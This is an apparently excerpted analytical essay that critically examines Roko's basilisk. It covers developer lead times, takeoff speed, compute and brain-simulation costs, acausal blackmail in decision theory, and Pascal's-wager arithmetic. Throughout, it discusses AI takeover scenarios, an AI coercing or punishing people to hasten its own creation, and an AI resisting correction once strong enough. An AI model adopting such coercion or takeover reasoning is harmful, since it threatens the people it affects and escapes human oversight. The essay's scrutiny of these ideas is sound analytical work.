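In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post, Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate others. Even with better technology, a small group normally does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it can earn more by selling the technology than by hoarding it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which Christiano considered conceivable but unlikely.

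One reader objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the whole world, because it might only have to defeat the major armies, or it could steal what others produce. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let it steal theirs.

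Christiano's figure depends on the size of the team. A company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same $10 trillion, so a 400-fold gain isn't obviously too small. But the company would have to turn better software into factories, weapons and electricity before it could match the rest of the world, and that would take time even if the software improved in weeks.

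Conquest can take fewer resources than outproducing everyone. Another reader mentioned Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. Others replied that these conquests depended heavily on European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, answered that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. This makes a decisive advantage easier to get than Christiano's calculation suggests, though human allies could turn against an AI that depends on them.

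### How close the leading developers are

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, because it sometimes replaces its own top model with a better one. OpenAI's o1-mini held first place from September 2024 until o1 replaced it in December, so OpenAI led for at least 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any higher score as a new lead, even when the difference is within the margin of error. The gap between the leading companies is therefore probably between a few weeks and a few months.

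Other developers are further behind. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the gap on cybersecurity is six to seven months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

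The leaders were still close in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Google model had been since February. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Its eight-point lead over Argon was as large as the average gap between open and closed models, so Anthropic may have pulled ahead for a while. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes how the same model overtook Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon to lead a different index.

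These figures don't show one company pulling far ahead of the others, even though METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. But they mostly cover released models, and Anthropic's unreleased ones may be further ahead. A small gap today could also become a large one later. In the example, the rival stays four months behind, yet the leader's advantage grows from 2 times to 400 times. To stay close during a fast takeoff, a rival would have to shorten its delay as quickly as the leader's doubling time shrank.

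### What could keep rivals close

If progress consists of many small innovations, as Hanson believes, most of them will spread before one company can collect enough to get far ahead, because researchers change employers, publish some of their methods and talk to one another. KatjaGrace adds that until AI does most of the research, most improvements come from people across the whole field, so other projects should be improving at a similar rate. A company would therefore have to gain most of its lead late in the takeoff, when its own AI was doing the work.

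A rival could erase even a late lead by stealing the leader's AI. One member of the reading group pointed out that a country has to build reactors and find fissile material to make its own nuclear weapons, but might need only some stolen thumb drives to get its own AI. Bostrom thought that even a rival closely watching the leader would need months to change its approach. The same reader couldn't see why it would take that long if the rival could run the leader's code. Another reader answered that the code might depend on the leader's hardware, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost. These delays seem more likely to last weeks than years, but in a fast takeoff a few weeks could be enough for the leader.

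Rivals also have to decide whether to start a takeoff of their own. In Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, two parties each choose whether to begin recursive self-improvement. A party that begins gains 1, and both suffer an expected loss of *r*. In one version, the loss is the same whether one party begins or both do. The first party's results are then:

| | Rival begins | Rival holds back |
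|---|---|---|
| First party begins | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |
| First party holds back | −*r* | 0 |

If the rival has begun, the first party does better by beginning too, however large *r* is, because it suffers the loss anyway. If the rival holds back and *r* is above 1, the first party does better by holding back too. So both can begin even though both would be better off if neither did. For example, when *r* is 1.5, each loses 0.5 if both begin and nothing if neither does.

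In this version of the game, once one takeoff starts, everyone else has a reason to start another, which makes several competing AIs more likely. But this requires rivals to know that the leader has begun and to have time to respond. If a second takeoff adds its own risk, they should start one only when *r* is below 1.

Governments could narrow the gap by forcing the leader to share its technology, or by sabotaging a foreign project with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. They would have a strong motive if they believed, as Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues, that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. But a government might also widen the gap by taking over its country's AI companies and merging them. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United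 States and about 10% to China. A single American project could therefore have about seven times as much as a single Chinese one, as well as a seven-month lead. With two-week doublings, that lead would become an advantage of nearly 40,000 times. Rivalry between companies may therefore protect better against a singleton than rivalry between countries.

### What several superintelligences would do to the scenario

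Suppose three companies build superintelligences within a few months of each other, and none of the AIs can overpower the other two. The donors in Roko's scenario would then have to guess what three AIs will want from them, not just one. Each AI might want people in the past to have supported the company that built it, and might count help for a competitor as harm. A donor who gave everything to one company could then face punishment from the other two AIs. Donors in 2010 had even less chance of guessing correctly, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet.

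The three AIs would make the same demands if they had the same goal. Roko was criticizing an AI that acted on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, and three successful versions of that design should agree on most things. But even if rival companies and governments know how to specify an AI's goals, they are unlikely to choose identical ones.

The other AIs could also stop the punisher. In a 2007 talk at Stanford, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro suggested that humans couldn't monitor AIs that think faster than they do, but that AIs could monitor one another. All of them would follow a constitution, and each would have an interest in stopping any that broke it. This could restrain even the most capable AI, as long as the others were together stronger than it.

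This protection works only if the other AIs care about the victims and find out what is happening to them, which could be difficult if the punisher runs simulations on its own computers. They might also agree to allow the punishment in return for something they want more. Even so, having several AIs makes the threat much harder to predict, because the donor has to guess how the superintelligences would bargain as well as what each of them wants.

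If the AIs did enforce a common constitution, they would together form a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since his term covers any single decision-making agency at the top. One reader in KatjaGrace's group gave "no extensive torture" as an example of a rule a singleton might impose on everyone else. Such a singleton would prevent Roko's punishment instead of carrying it out. The scenario therefore needs a singleton with particular goals, and a fast takeoff doesn't give it those goals.

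The same reader thought that even if no AI gained a decisive advantage during the takeoff, one almost certainly would eventually, because it could then keep that advantage for billions of years. There is little evidence for or against this. If it is true, Roko's singleton could still appear long after a takeoff that had several winners, but people alive today might have no way to foresee or assist its creation.

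## How much could a superintelligence command, and what would punishment cost?

Retellings of the basilisk often give the AI almost unlimited resources, without distinguishing between intelligence, computing power, and control over matter and energy. An AI could have plenty of one and very little of another. Even if it were the best algorithm designer in the world, it would still run on chips that somebody owns, and those chips would need electricity from a power station that it couldn't build with intelligence alone.

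To carry out the punishment, the AI needs the intelligence to work out how to simulate a person and the computing power to run the simulation. If anyone objects, it also needs enough physical control to keep them away from its data centres.

### Brilliant at AI research, ordinary at the rest

Intelligence itself may consist of several distinct abilities, as Chalmers pointed out. The model by Cunningham and colleagues separates "narrow" capability, which helps improve algorithms, from "broad" capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms doesn't include broad capability.

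How far practical ability lags behind depends on how much each algorithmic gain improves it. Suppose doubling efficiency used to make AI 10% better at practical work but later makes it only 5% better. Research would then have to go about twice as fast to keep practical ability improving at the same rate. The benefit could shrink like this if ordinary training were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while a shortage of data held it back in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues find that plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. They admit that this split is too simple, since a narrow acceleration would probably also include much of mathematics and programming.

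AI's progress has so far had little effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Firms can take years to make use of a new technology, so the survey is weak evidence about what AI can do. But an AI that needed people to build things for it would face some of the same delay.

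If the basilisk were superhuman only at improving algorithms, it might not know enough neuroscience to simulate a person. That takes detailed knowledge of how brains work, much of which has to come from slow experiments on living tissue.

### Robots that build robots

The supply of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow by only 1% during a three-day takeoff. To command much more than the existing supply, the AI would need new factories and power stations.

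In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast physical production could grow if AI could do all human work, including operating machines. He considers the machines the easy part. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so machines can already do skilled work if something competent controls them. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, could pay for itself in six weeks.

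His growth estimate comes from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. Together they show how fast the economy could grow if its output went into expanding production, including building robot workers. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly mainly because extra factories are useless without extra workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce.

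| What grows | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, at the recent pace | 7 months | 6 years |
| Automated economy, at its fastest | about 1 year | 10 years |
| Automated economy, reinvesting half its output | 20 months | 17 years |
| Automated economy without fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 | up to 20 years |

The figures for the automated economy assume that robots already run it. Getting to that point takes longer because autonomous robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce today. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. At that rate, electricity supply would grow by less than a third during Chan and colleagues' eighteen months, in which the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold.

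Limited electricity also makes it doubtful that the chip supply can keep growing at its recent pace, which would multiply it nearly 120-fold over those four years. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu report in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that the energy efficiency of graphics processors, which run most AI, has doubled about every 2.7 years. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, the chips would need more than forty times as much electricity as now, which is possible only while AI uses a small share of total electricity.

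Binder answers several objections to such fast growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, so costlier ore would hardly slow growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, but solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace it, though the economy would then double more slowly. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers could move to it from all the others, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers.

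Growth could be faster than the one-year figure implies, because Binder assumes that AI invents nothing new. It could also be slower, because the tables describe an economy that grows a few per cent a year, and nobody has tried to double every industry at once. His answers are more convincing about the long run than about the first few years, when an AI without much physical power would still depend on people who could switch it off.

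### How much computing the Earth could support

Yearly doubling can't go on for long on one planet. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the limit for computing on Earth at about 2 × 10^38 operations a year, assuming that computers get 1% of the energy the Earth gives off. That 1% is about a hundred times as much energy as people use today. If energy production doubled every year, it would reach that level in seven years. *GATE*'s estimates range from 8 × 10^34 operations a year with today's energy supply to 5 × 10^41 with the Earth's whole energy budget.

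These figures also depend on how efficient chips can become. Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy that today's type of chip could use to switch transistors and send signals along wires, allowing for leaking current. Erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat, and a transistor probably needs ten to a hundred times that much energy to work reliably. They concluded that such chips could reach about 4.7 × 10^15 simple operations per joule, roughly 200 times the present level. That would take about 21 years at the historical pace.

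Other kinds of computer might do better. Ho and colleagues leave out "reversible" designs, which can avoid much of the waste heat because they don't throw information away. The ultimate limit is far higher still. According to Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, a computer with energy *E* can perform at most

> operations per second = 2E ÷ πħ

where ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics. For a one-kilogram computer this gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but only if all the energy locked up in its mass goes into computing. Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach the limit, however ingenious the design. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes even the much milder limit based on erasing bits as a yardstick far beyond current hardware.

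Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, uses another author's rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second. That is about 160 billion times the central limit in *GATE*. If each operation used as little energy as Ho and colleagues think possible for today's kind of chip, the computer would need more than half the Sun's output. Building it would require converting a planet with much better technology than today's, so it would come at a far later stage than the end of a fast takeoff.

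### The price of eighty years

Punishing one simulated person takes much less computing power than a planet-sized computer would have. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power. One was to count the operations needed to model its cells and connections. Another was to take a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain.

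He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to do what the brain does. He considered estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and put the chance that more than 10^21 would be needed at under 10%. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

Eighty years last about 2.5 billion seconds, so a lifetime at 10^15 operations per second takes

> 10^15 × 2.5 × 10^9 = 2.5 × 10^24 operations

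Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second. That matches Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain, so 200,000 H100s could do a lifetime's worth of operations in three and a half hours. The table also shows how many lifetimes' worth of operations the Earth could support each second at the central limit in *GATE*.

| Operations per second for one brain | 80 years on 200,000 H100s | 80-year lives per second at the Earth's limit |
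|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 minutes | 250 million |
| 10^15 | 3.5 hours | 2.5 million |
| 10^17 | 15 days | 25,000 |
| 10^21 | 400 years | 2 or 3 |

The planet-sized computer would take a few billionths of a billionth of a second to simulate a human lifetime at 10^15 operations per second. Bostrom calculated that simulating every human mind in history would need less than a millionth of such a computer's power for one second.

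At the central estimate, simulating a victim is already affordable. If an H100 draws 700 watts and electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour, eighty years of simulation on one chip would use about $49,000 worth of electricity, not counting the price of the chip. If very low-precision arithmetic is good enough, the electricity would cost about $15 at the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues calculated. At that limit, the eternal punishment in some retellings would cost about 19 cents a year for each victim.

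The three and a half hours is a measure of computation, though, and the AI may not be able to simulate a life that quickly. Each moment in a brain depends on the one before, so splitting one life among 200,000 chips may not make it run 200,000 times faster. The AI could more easily simulate 200,000 people at normal speed for eighty years, which takes the same number of operations per second.

Memory could be a bigger problem. Carlsmith mentions a researcher whose brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its connections. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so simulating one person would take 125,000 of them. If those chips could run the simulation only at normal speed, eighty years of electricity could cost up to $6 billion. With today's AI chips, memory seems harder to supply than processing power. Bostrom thought it would be no harder, which may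 be true of computers designed for the purpose.

A simulated person also needs surroundings. Bostrom expects these to require little computing power compared with the brain, because human senses take in only about 10^8 bits per second. The computer could leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail only when someone looked through a microscope. If the person noticed a mistake, the computer could edit their memory or go back a few seconds and try again. A punisher could use even less computing power, since it wouldn't need to convince its victims that they were in the real world.

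All of these estimates assume that the AI knows how to build the simulation. Carlsmith says the right software may be very hard to create. His estimate also concerns performance at tasks, which a program might match without feeling anything, whereas punishment requires a simulation that can suffer. Bostrom assumes that copying the brain's computations in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would produce conscious experience. Many philosophers accept this, but if it is false, more computing power would not make the simulation conscious. If it is true but requires more detail, the lower rows of the table are more realistic.

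### Rebuilding someone who has died

More computing power does little to help the AI find out whom to simulate. To copy a particular person, the AI needs to know how that person's brain was wired, and the wiring decays after death. The wiki entry *Roko's basilisk* objects that the AI would need an incredible amount of data that no longer existed and that it couldn't recover without reversing entropy.

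The objection is strong. Lloyd explains that when a computer erases a bit, the information has to go somewhere, for example into the microscopic motion of molecules. The same is true of a decaying brain, so its information may survive, but the AI would have to track down countless molecules that have been colliding with others for decades.

The AI could instead use what the person left behind. Ten million words of emails and posts take up about 60 megabytes, or six billionths of the 10,000 terabytes in Carlsmith's example. The AI wouldn't need all the missing data, because human brains have much in common and many wiring details probably don't matter. But people with different memories and private thoughts could have written the same emails. If everything that survives fits two different people equally well, a superintelligence can't tell which of them existed. According to the same entry,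 some LessWrong users still took the danger seriously enough to look for ways to erase the evidence of themselves.

Turchin's *Back to the Future* describes a way around the missing information. A benevolent AI that wanted to rescue people from past suffering could generate all possible minds at random, and the dead would be among them. A hostile AI could try the same, but every unknown bit doubles the number of candidates. At 10^15 operations per second for each brain, Bostrom's planet-sized computer could run about 10^34 eighty-year lives in a billion years. That would cover every combination of only 113 unknown bits, about as much information as fourteen letters of text. Running each candidate for one second instead of eighty years would raise that limit by only 31 bits.

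Turchin therefore imagines galaxy-sized AIs that divide the work among many universes. Even if that were possible, it would be a strange way to punish anyone, because the AI would create stingy donors who never existed along with those who did, and it would create the same ones no matter what any real donor had done.

Turchin's scheme assumes that a perfect copy of a person would be the same person. He says that "hostile resurrection is impossible" if identity depends on an unbroken stream of consciousness. Someone who thinks of the copy as a stranger might still pity it, but would have no selfish reason to fear its punishment.

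A takeoff within the donors' lifetimes removes the reconstruction problem, because the AI could examine their living brains. The date of the takeoff therefore matters as much as its speed. Someone who was 30 when Roko wrote his post will be 85 in 2065, so they would probably live through a twenty-year takeoff that began in 2030, but they would not be alive for a three-day takeoff in 2150.

The AI wouldn't need simulations to punish people who were still alive, and Roko doesn't mention any in his passage about a "living hell". It would have to find out who had known about the risk and how much they had given, which bank records and old forum posts might show. It would also need power over those people. The punishment could then require only a locked room, food and a guard, which governments already provide for millions of prisoners.

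## Would a fast takeoff give an AI a reason to punish?

An AI would need a reason to punish people even if doing so cost only a few dollars. Suppose the takeoff has happened and one AI has no rivals. The donors decided how much to give years earlier, so nothing the AI does to them now can change those decisions or speed up its own creation.

### Nothing left to gain

In a 2014 Reddit discussion, Yudkowsky called the AI's apparent lack of a reason to punish the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk. People usually punish to deter others, reform the offender or enforce cooperation, and RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* points out that none of these reasons seems to apply. Jailing a thief may deter the next one, but the AI only has to come into existence once, so it has no later donors to influence. A kidnapper who backs down will find it harder to frighten the next family, but the AI has no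 such reputation to protect, because it never threatened anyone and the donors imagined the threat themselves.

Even an AI with vast resources loses money by punishing someone if it gains nothing in return. If the cost of eighty years of punishment fell from $49,000 to $15, the AI would still be $15 worse off.

An AI might want to hurt people as an end in itself, and then it would need no other reason to punish them. Complying with its demands wouldn't reliably protect anyone. A fast takeoff wouldn't create such a goal, but it would leave people less time to notice it.

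When an AI has nothing to gain from punishing people, even a far-fetched reason not to could be enough to stop it. One reason RationalWiki suggests is that the AI can't be sure its world is real, because a more powerful AI might be simulating it to see how it treats people.

### Alice and Bob

Roko's answer came from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In causal decision theory, the version most popular with specialists, an agent picks the action that will cause the best results.

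The prisoner's dilemma shows where causal reasoning can go wrong. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two causal reasoners end up with $1 each. If the other player is an exact copy who will make the same choice, the only possible results are $10 each and $1 each, so cooperating is better. A causal reasoner still defects, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice.

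Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory to deal with such cases. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were deciding for every copy and every accurate prediction of itself. Some of those predictions may have been made in the past, so Roko argued that a future AI could influence people today.

Suppose Alice has read the source code of Bob, an AI that somebody will build later, and is certain that he will exist. If Bob is a causal reasoner, she can see that he won't bother to punish her, so she keeps her money. But if Bob follows timeless decision theory, he may treat her reading of his code as another instance of his own decision. He then gets her to pay before he exists by being an AI that punishes people who don't pay.

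Suppose Bob threatens to punish a woman unless she gives him money. The money is worth 100 to him, and punishing her would leave him worse off by 1. If he would punish her for refusing, she pays, and he gets 100 without having to punish anyone. If he wouldn't, he gets nothing. Bob only has to carry out the threat against people who don't give in to it.

With many donors, the resources needed for punishment matter. Suppose 1,000 people know about the threat. Each one who gives in is worth 100 units of resources to the AI, and punishing each one who doesn't uses 1 unit. The AI gains from the policy if at least ten people give in because of it. If punishment takes a hundredth as much, one person is enough. So great wealth helps an AI that reasons this way. But if nobody's decision depends on what the AI would really do, the policy is a net loss however few resources it uses.

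*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post that takes the threat seriously, suggests that the AI could save resources by punishing people in only a small, random share of possible universes, though this would reduce the danger to each donor. It also raises the possibility that a friendlier superintelligence elsewhere in the universe might take some of the AI's territory because it tortured people, a loss that wealth might not reduce. If the expected loss were a millionth of everything the AI could reach, the threat would be worthwhile only if it increased the AI's presence across possible worlds by at least a millionth.

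### Yudkowsky's replies

Alice could respond to Bob's real intentions only because she had his source code, and nobody has the source code of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to make themselves a target for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

He also pointed out that the AI would do best if people believed its threat but it never carried it out. Someone who donates because of a frightening blog post gives the same amount whether or not the future AI would punish people, so an AI that never punishes gets the same money without using resources on punishment. The AI would have a reason to follow through only if donors could tell whether it would punish people and gave money only if it would.

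*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that many people remain deeply disturbed by the idea despite years of counterarguments, and that some of them seem likely to act on it. RationalWiki reports some evidence of anxiety from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community. Of 1,606 people, 142 said they had felt anxious about the basilisk, and another 189 said they had, but only because they worry about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical. They were also reacting to a story, and would have been just as anxious if every future AI were going to be harmless. Their fear shows that the threat can upset people, but it doesn't give an AI a reason to carry out the threat.

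Yudkowsky's third reply was that a sensible agent would refuse to give in to blackmail. In his angry comment under Roko's post, he recommended accepting acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail. If Alice never gives in to threats and Bob can predict this, he gains nothing by threatening her. Carrying out the threat would leave him with a loss of 1, so he does better by leaving her alone.

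Bob might try to get around this by committing first, so that Alice has to choose between paying and suffering. Yudkowsky later discussed such races to commit, though not in connection with the basilisk. Suppose two people have to agree on how to split $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below five sixths, so the demand would earn slightly less on average than the fair share of $5. If the fair payment to a blackmailer is zero, the same rule means never paying.

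One commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* went further and threatened to build a hostile AI to spite the basilisk unless it went far out of its way to please him. He was probably joking, but his comment shows that the scenario barely explains why only the AI gets to make demands.

Nobody has proved that a sound agent would refuse every threat of this kind. Yudkowsky said that a formal proof would need a better version of timeless decision theory, and his own long paper on the theory didn't give a complete version. A frightened person might also fail to refuse, because understanding a decision theory is different from implementing it, as a comment under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* points out. But the same distinction makes that person a poor substitute for Alice, since reading about timeless decision theory doesn't tie anyone's choices to those of a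 future AI.

A LessWrong user called Tailcalled argued that the AI probably wouldn't use timeless decision theory on people who lived before it. An AI that starts out as a causal reasoner has a good reason to become one that honours its deals, because others will then treat it differently, but that reason applies only to deals made after the change. Recursive self-improvement would give the AI many chances to change how it makes decisions, but on this argument it would never have a reason to punish donors from 2010. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replies that the AI's decision could still have a logical connection to the past, as Bob's does to Alice's. This reply works only if the AI already cares about such connections, which Tailcalled's causal reasoner does not.

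### Predicting an AI that has rewritten itself

A long series of self-improvements should make the AI much harder to predict. Suppose a donor understands exactly how today's best AI would handle threats, and each new generation has a 95% chance of handling them the same way as the last. The chance that nothing has changed is 60% after ten generations and 8% after 49, the number in Chalmers's example of a hundredfold increase in intelligence. These percentages are only illustrative, but the scenario requires both an AI that has improved beyond anyone's ability to oppose it and a donor who can still predict what it will do.

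An AI might deliberately keep its goals the same as it improves. If it wants to save lives, it has a reason to build successors that want the same thing. Its goals could then be easier to predict than its design. But whether it punishes donors also depends on how it reasons about threats, which may change as it tries to improve its reasoning.

People can also predict some things about a mind far more capable than theirs. Nobody can reliably guess a strong chess program's next move, but anyone who knows the rules can guess that it would normally give up a pawn before its queen. Similarly, a superintelligence would probably prefer more energy to less. This kind of prediction isn't precise enough for the basilisk, because an AI would want the donations whether it would really punish people or only wanted them to think so.

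*Acausal normalcy* suggests that two agents can predict each other without simulation by writing arguments or formal proofs about each other, which takes much less computation. A donor might then need only a short proof that the AI would punish people who refused. But that proof would have to either start from facts about the AI's design, which doesn't exist yet, or show that every sufficiently intelligent agent punishes such people. Nobody has shown the latter, and Yudkowsky's arguments count against it.

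Roko's donors would have to predict whether the AI rewards generosity, punishes meanness or ignores the past. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* defends timeless reasoning with Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, which may suggest that only the AI has to be good at predicting. In the puzzle, a player can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to leave the open one, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The player can do well without knowing how the predictor works, but does know the rule for filling the closed box. Roko's donors don't know how the AI would respond to their choice.

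### Three days, three years or fifty years

How long the takeoff lasts affects whether donors can still speed it up, whether people can change the AI's goals, and who is alive when it ends. The comparison below is an inference, and its durations are only examples.

| Length of takeoff | Can donors still affect the date? | Can people still change the AI's goals? | Are the donors alive at the end? |
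|---|---|---|---|
| three days | only before it starts | almost certainly not after it starts | nearly all |
| three years | yes, but less as AI takes over the research | yes, until the AI can resist | most |
| fifty years | yes, for decades | yes, many times | many have died |

If the takeoff lasted three days, making it instant would save about 450,000 lives at the current death rate, while starting it a year earlier would save about 55 million. An AI with the goal of saving lives would therefore care about the donors of previous years, who would have the least evidence to act on. Its makers would also have to choose the right goals in advance, since no government or company is likely to retrain a system during a three-day takeoff.

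In the three-year case, individual donors would have very little influence. Suppose the leading project spends $100 billion a year and its progress is proportional to its spending. A gift of $1,000 would bring superintelligence forward by about a third of a second. At 150,000 deaths a day, that is about half a life, which would still matter to an AI that counts every death. But research rarely speeds up in proportion to spending, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

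People would also have time to study the AI while it was still weak enough to correct. They could test whether it made threats or carried them out, and retrain it if it did. Yudkowsky said that if he expected a particular design to torture people who hadn't helped, he would build a different AI. He also thought an AI acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes would obviously never do this. Later versions of the scenario avoid that objection by replacing Roko's benevolent AI with one whose goal is simply to exist.

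During a takeoff lasting fifty years, an AI that wanted money could ask for it, earn it or make an ordinary threat, which governments could respond to. Someone aged 30 at the start would be 80 at the end. If a donor had died, the AI would have to reconstruct them before it could punish them.

A takeoff of intermediate speed is probably the most favourable to the scenario. During a slow takeoff, the better people can predict a punishment, the better their chance of preventing it. A very fast takeoff leaves them little basis for predicting it and little chance of preventing it. At an intermediate speed, people might learn enough about the AI to expect punishment but fail to agree on how to stop it, and most of them would still be alive when it took over. Even then, the scenario requires somebody to change their behaviour because of what the AI is actually going to do.

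### One chance in 500

In December 2010, Roko put the chance of harm at about one in 500 and wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He didn't explain how he arrived at the figure. If he meant the chance that the whole scenario was true, its five premises would need to average about a 29% chance, each given the ones before it.

That seems much too high for the last premise, that the AI carries out a threat people foresaw. Suppose instead that one in 500 is the chance of that premise alone, if all the others are true. All the numbers in this table are made up to show the arithmetic.

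| Premise | Chance, given the ones above | Chance that all are true so far |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence explosion happens | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| One AI ends up without rivals | 30% | 1 in 7 |
| Punishment is cheap for it | 90% | 1 in 7 |
| Earlier arrival saves lives, and donors can hasten it | 50% | 1 in 15 |
| It carries out the threat | 1 in 500 | 1 in 7,400 |

A fast takeoff would mainly affect the first three rows. If all three were certain, the final chance would rise from one in 7,400 to one in 1,000. It would still be low because the AI is unlikely to have a reason to punish anyone.

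RationalWiki lists several more conditions, including that a simulated copy must count as the same person. It also warns that extra details make a story more convincing but less probable. An account of the AI's motives, its simulations and its views on decision theory feels more complete than a claim that something bad might happen, but more of it has to be true.

### Pascal's wager and the opposite AI

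A small probability of punishment isn't enough reason to ignore the threat if the punishment is large enough. In Pascal's wager the punishment is infinite, but the same reasoning can work with a finite one. Suppose giving away all one's spare money is as bad as one year of punishment and would remove the danger.

| Chance of punishment | Length of punishment | Average expected punishment |
|---|---|---|
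| 1 in 7,400 | 80 years | 4 days |
| 1 in 7,400 | 1 million years | 135 years |
| 1 in a billion | 1 trillion years | 1,000 years |

Giving everything away isn't worth it in the first row, but it is in the other two, even though the last probability is tiny. Roko used this kind of reasoning in the original discussion. When somebody suggested that even one in a billion was too high a probability for his AI, he answered that 10^50 lives were at stake. On LessWrong, people call the general problem Pascal's mugging. Anyone can make a threat more frightening by increasing the punishment, and the probability may not fall as quickly as the punishment grows.

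The usual reply to Pascal's wager is that there might be many gods, and that one could punish unbelievers while another punished people who pretended to believe out of self-interest. Similarly, one AI might punish people who didn't help create it, while another might punish people who did. RationalWiki mentions Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer hates humanity for creating it, so a donor who helped build it would have made things worse.

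If an AI that punishes non-donors and one that punishes donors are equally likely and equally cruel, donating removes one danger and adds another of the same size. The two cancel out however long the punishment lasts, but only if they are exactly equal. Suppose the AI that punishes non-donors has a chance of one in a billion, and the one that punishes donors has a chance of 1.1 in a billion. With a trillion-year punishment, donating adds 100 years of expected punishment. If the chances are reversed, it removes 100 years. Nobody can estimate the probability of a future superintelligence's motives to within one in ten billion, so the calculation can't show whether donating is safer.

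*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that Roko's AI is more likely than one that resents its creators. Roko's AI could come from our own planet within a few decades, and wanting to exist seems more natural than resenting one's creators. This is the best reply to the many-gods argument, and it makes the basilisk somewhat less arbitrary than Pascal's god. But an AI can want to exist without punishing anyone. The user Interstice, whose argument the post discusses, also pointed out that many AIs might compete for influence over their human creators. Each would have a reason to punish people who gave in to the others.

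The post's answer is that AIs clever enough for timeless reasoning should be able to cooperate instead of making contradictory threats. They might, but they could just as well agree not to threaten people at all. According to the post, they might adopt such a rule, but it might not protect humans, because humans can't take part in the bargaining. Even if that is true, an agreement to ignore humans wouldn't give the AIs a reason to torture them.

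Roko eventually came to a similar view. According to RationalWiki, he argued in 2020 that the many-gods objection defeats the basilisk just as it defeats Pascal's wager.
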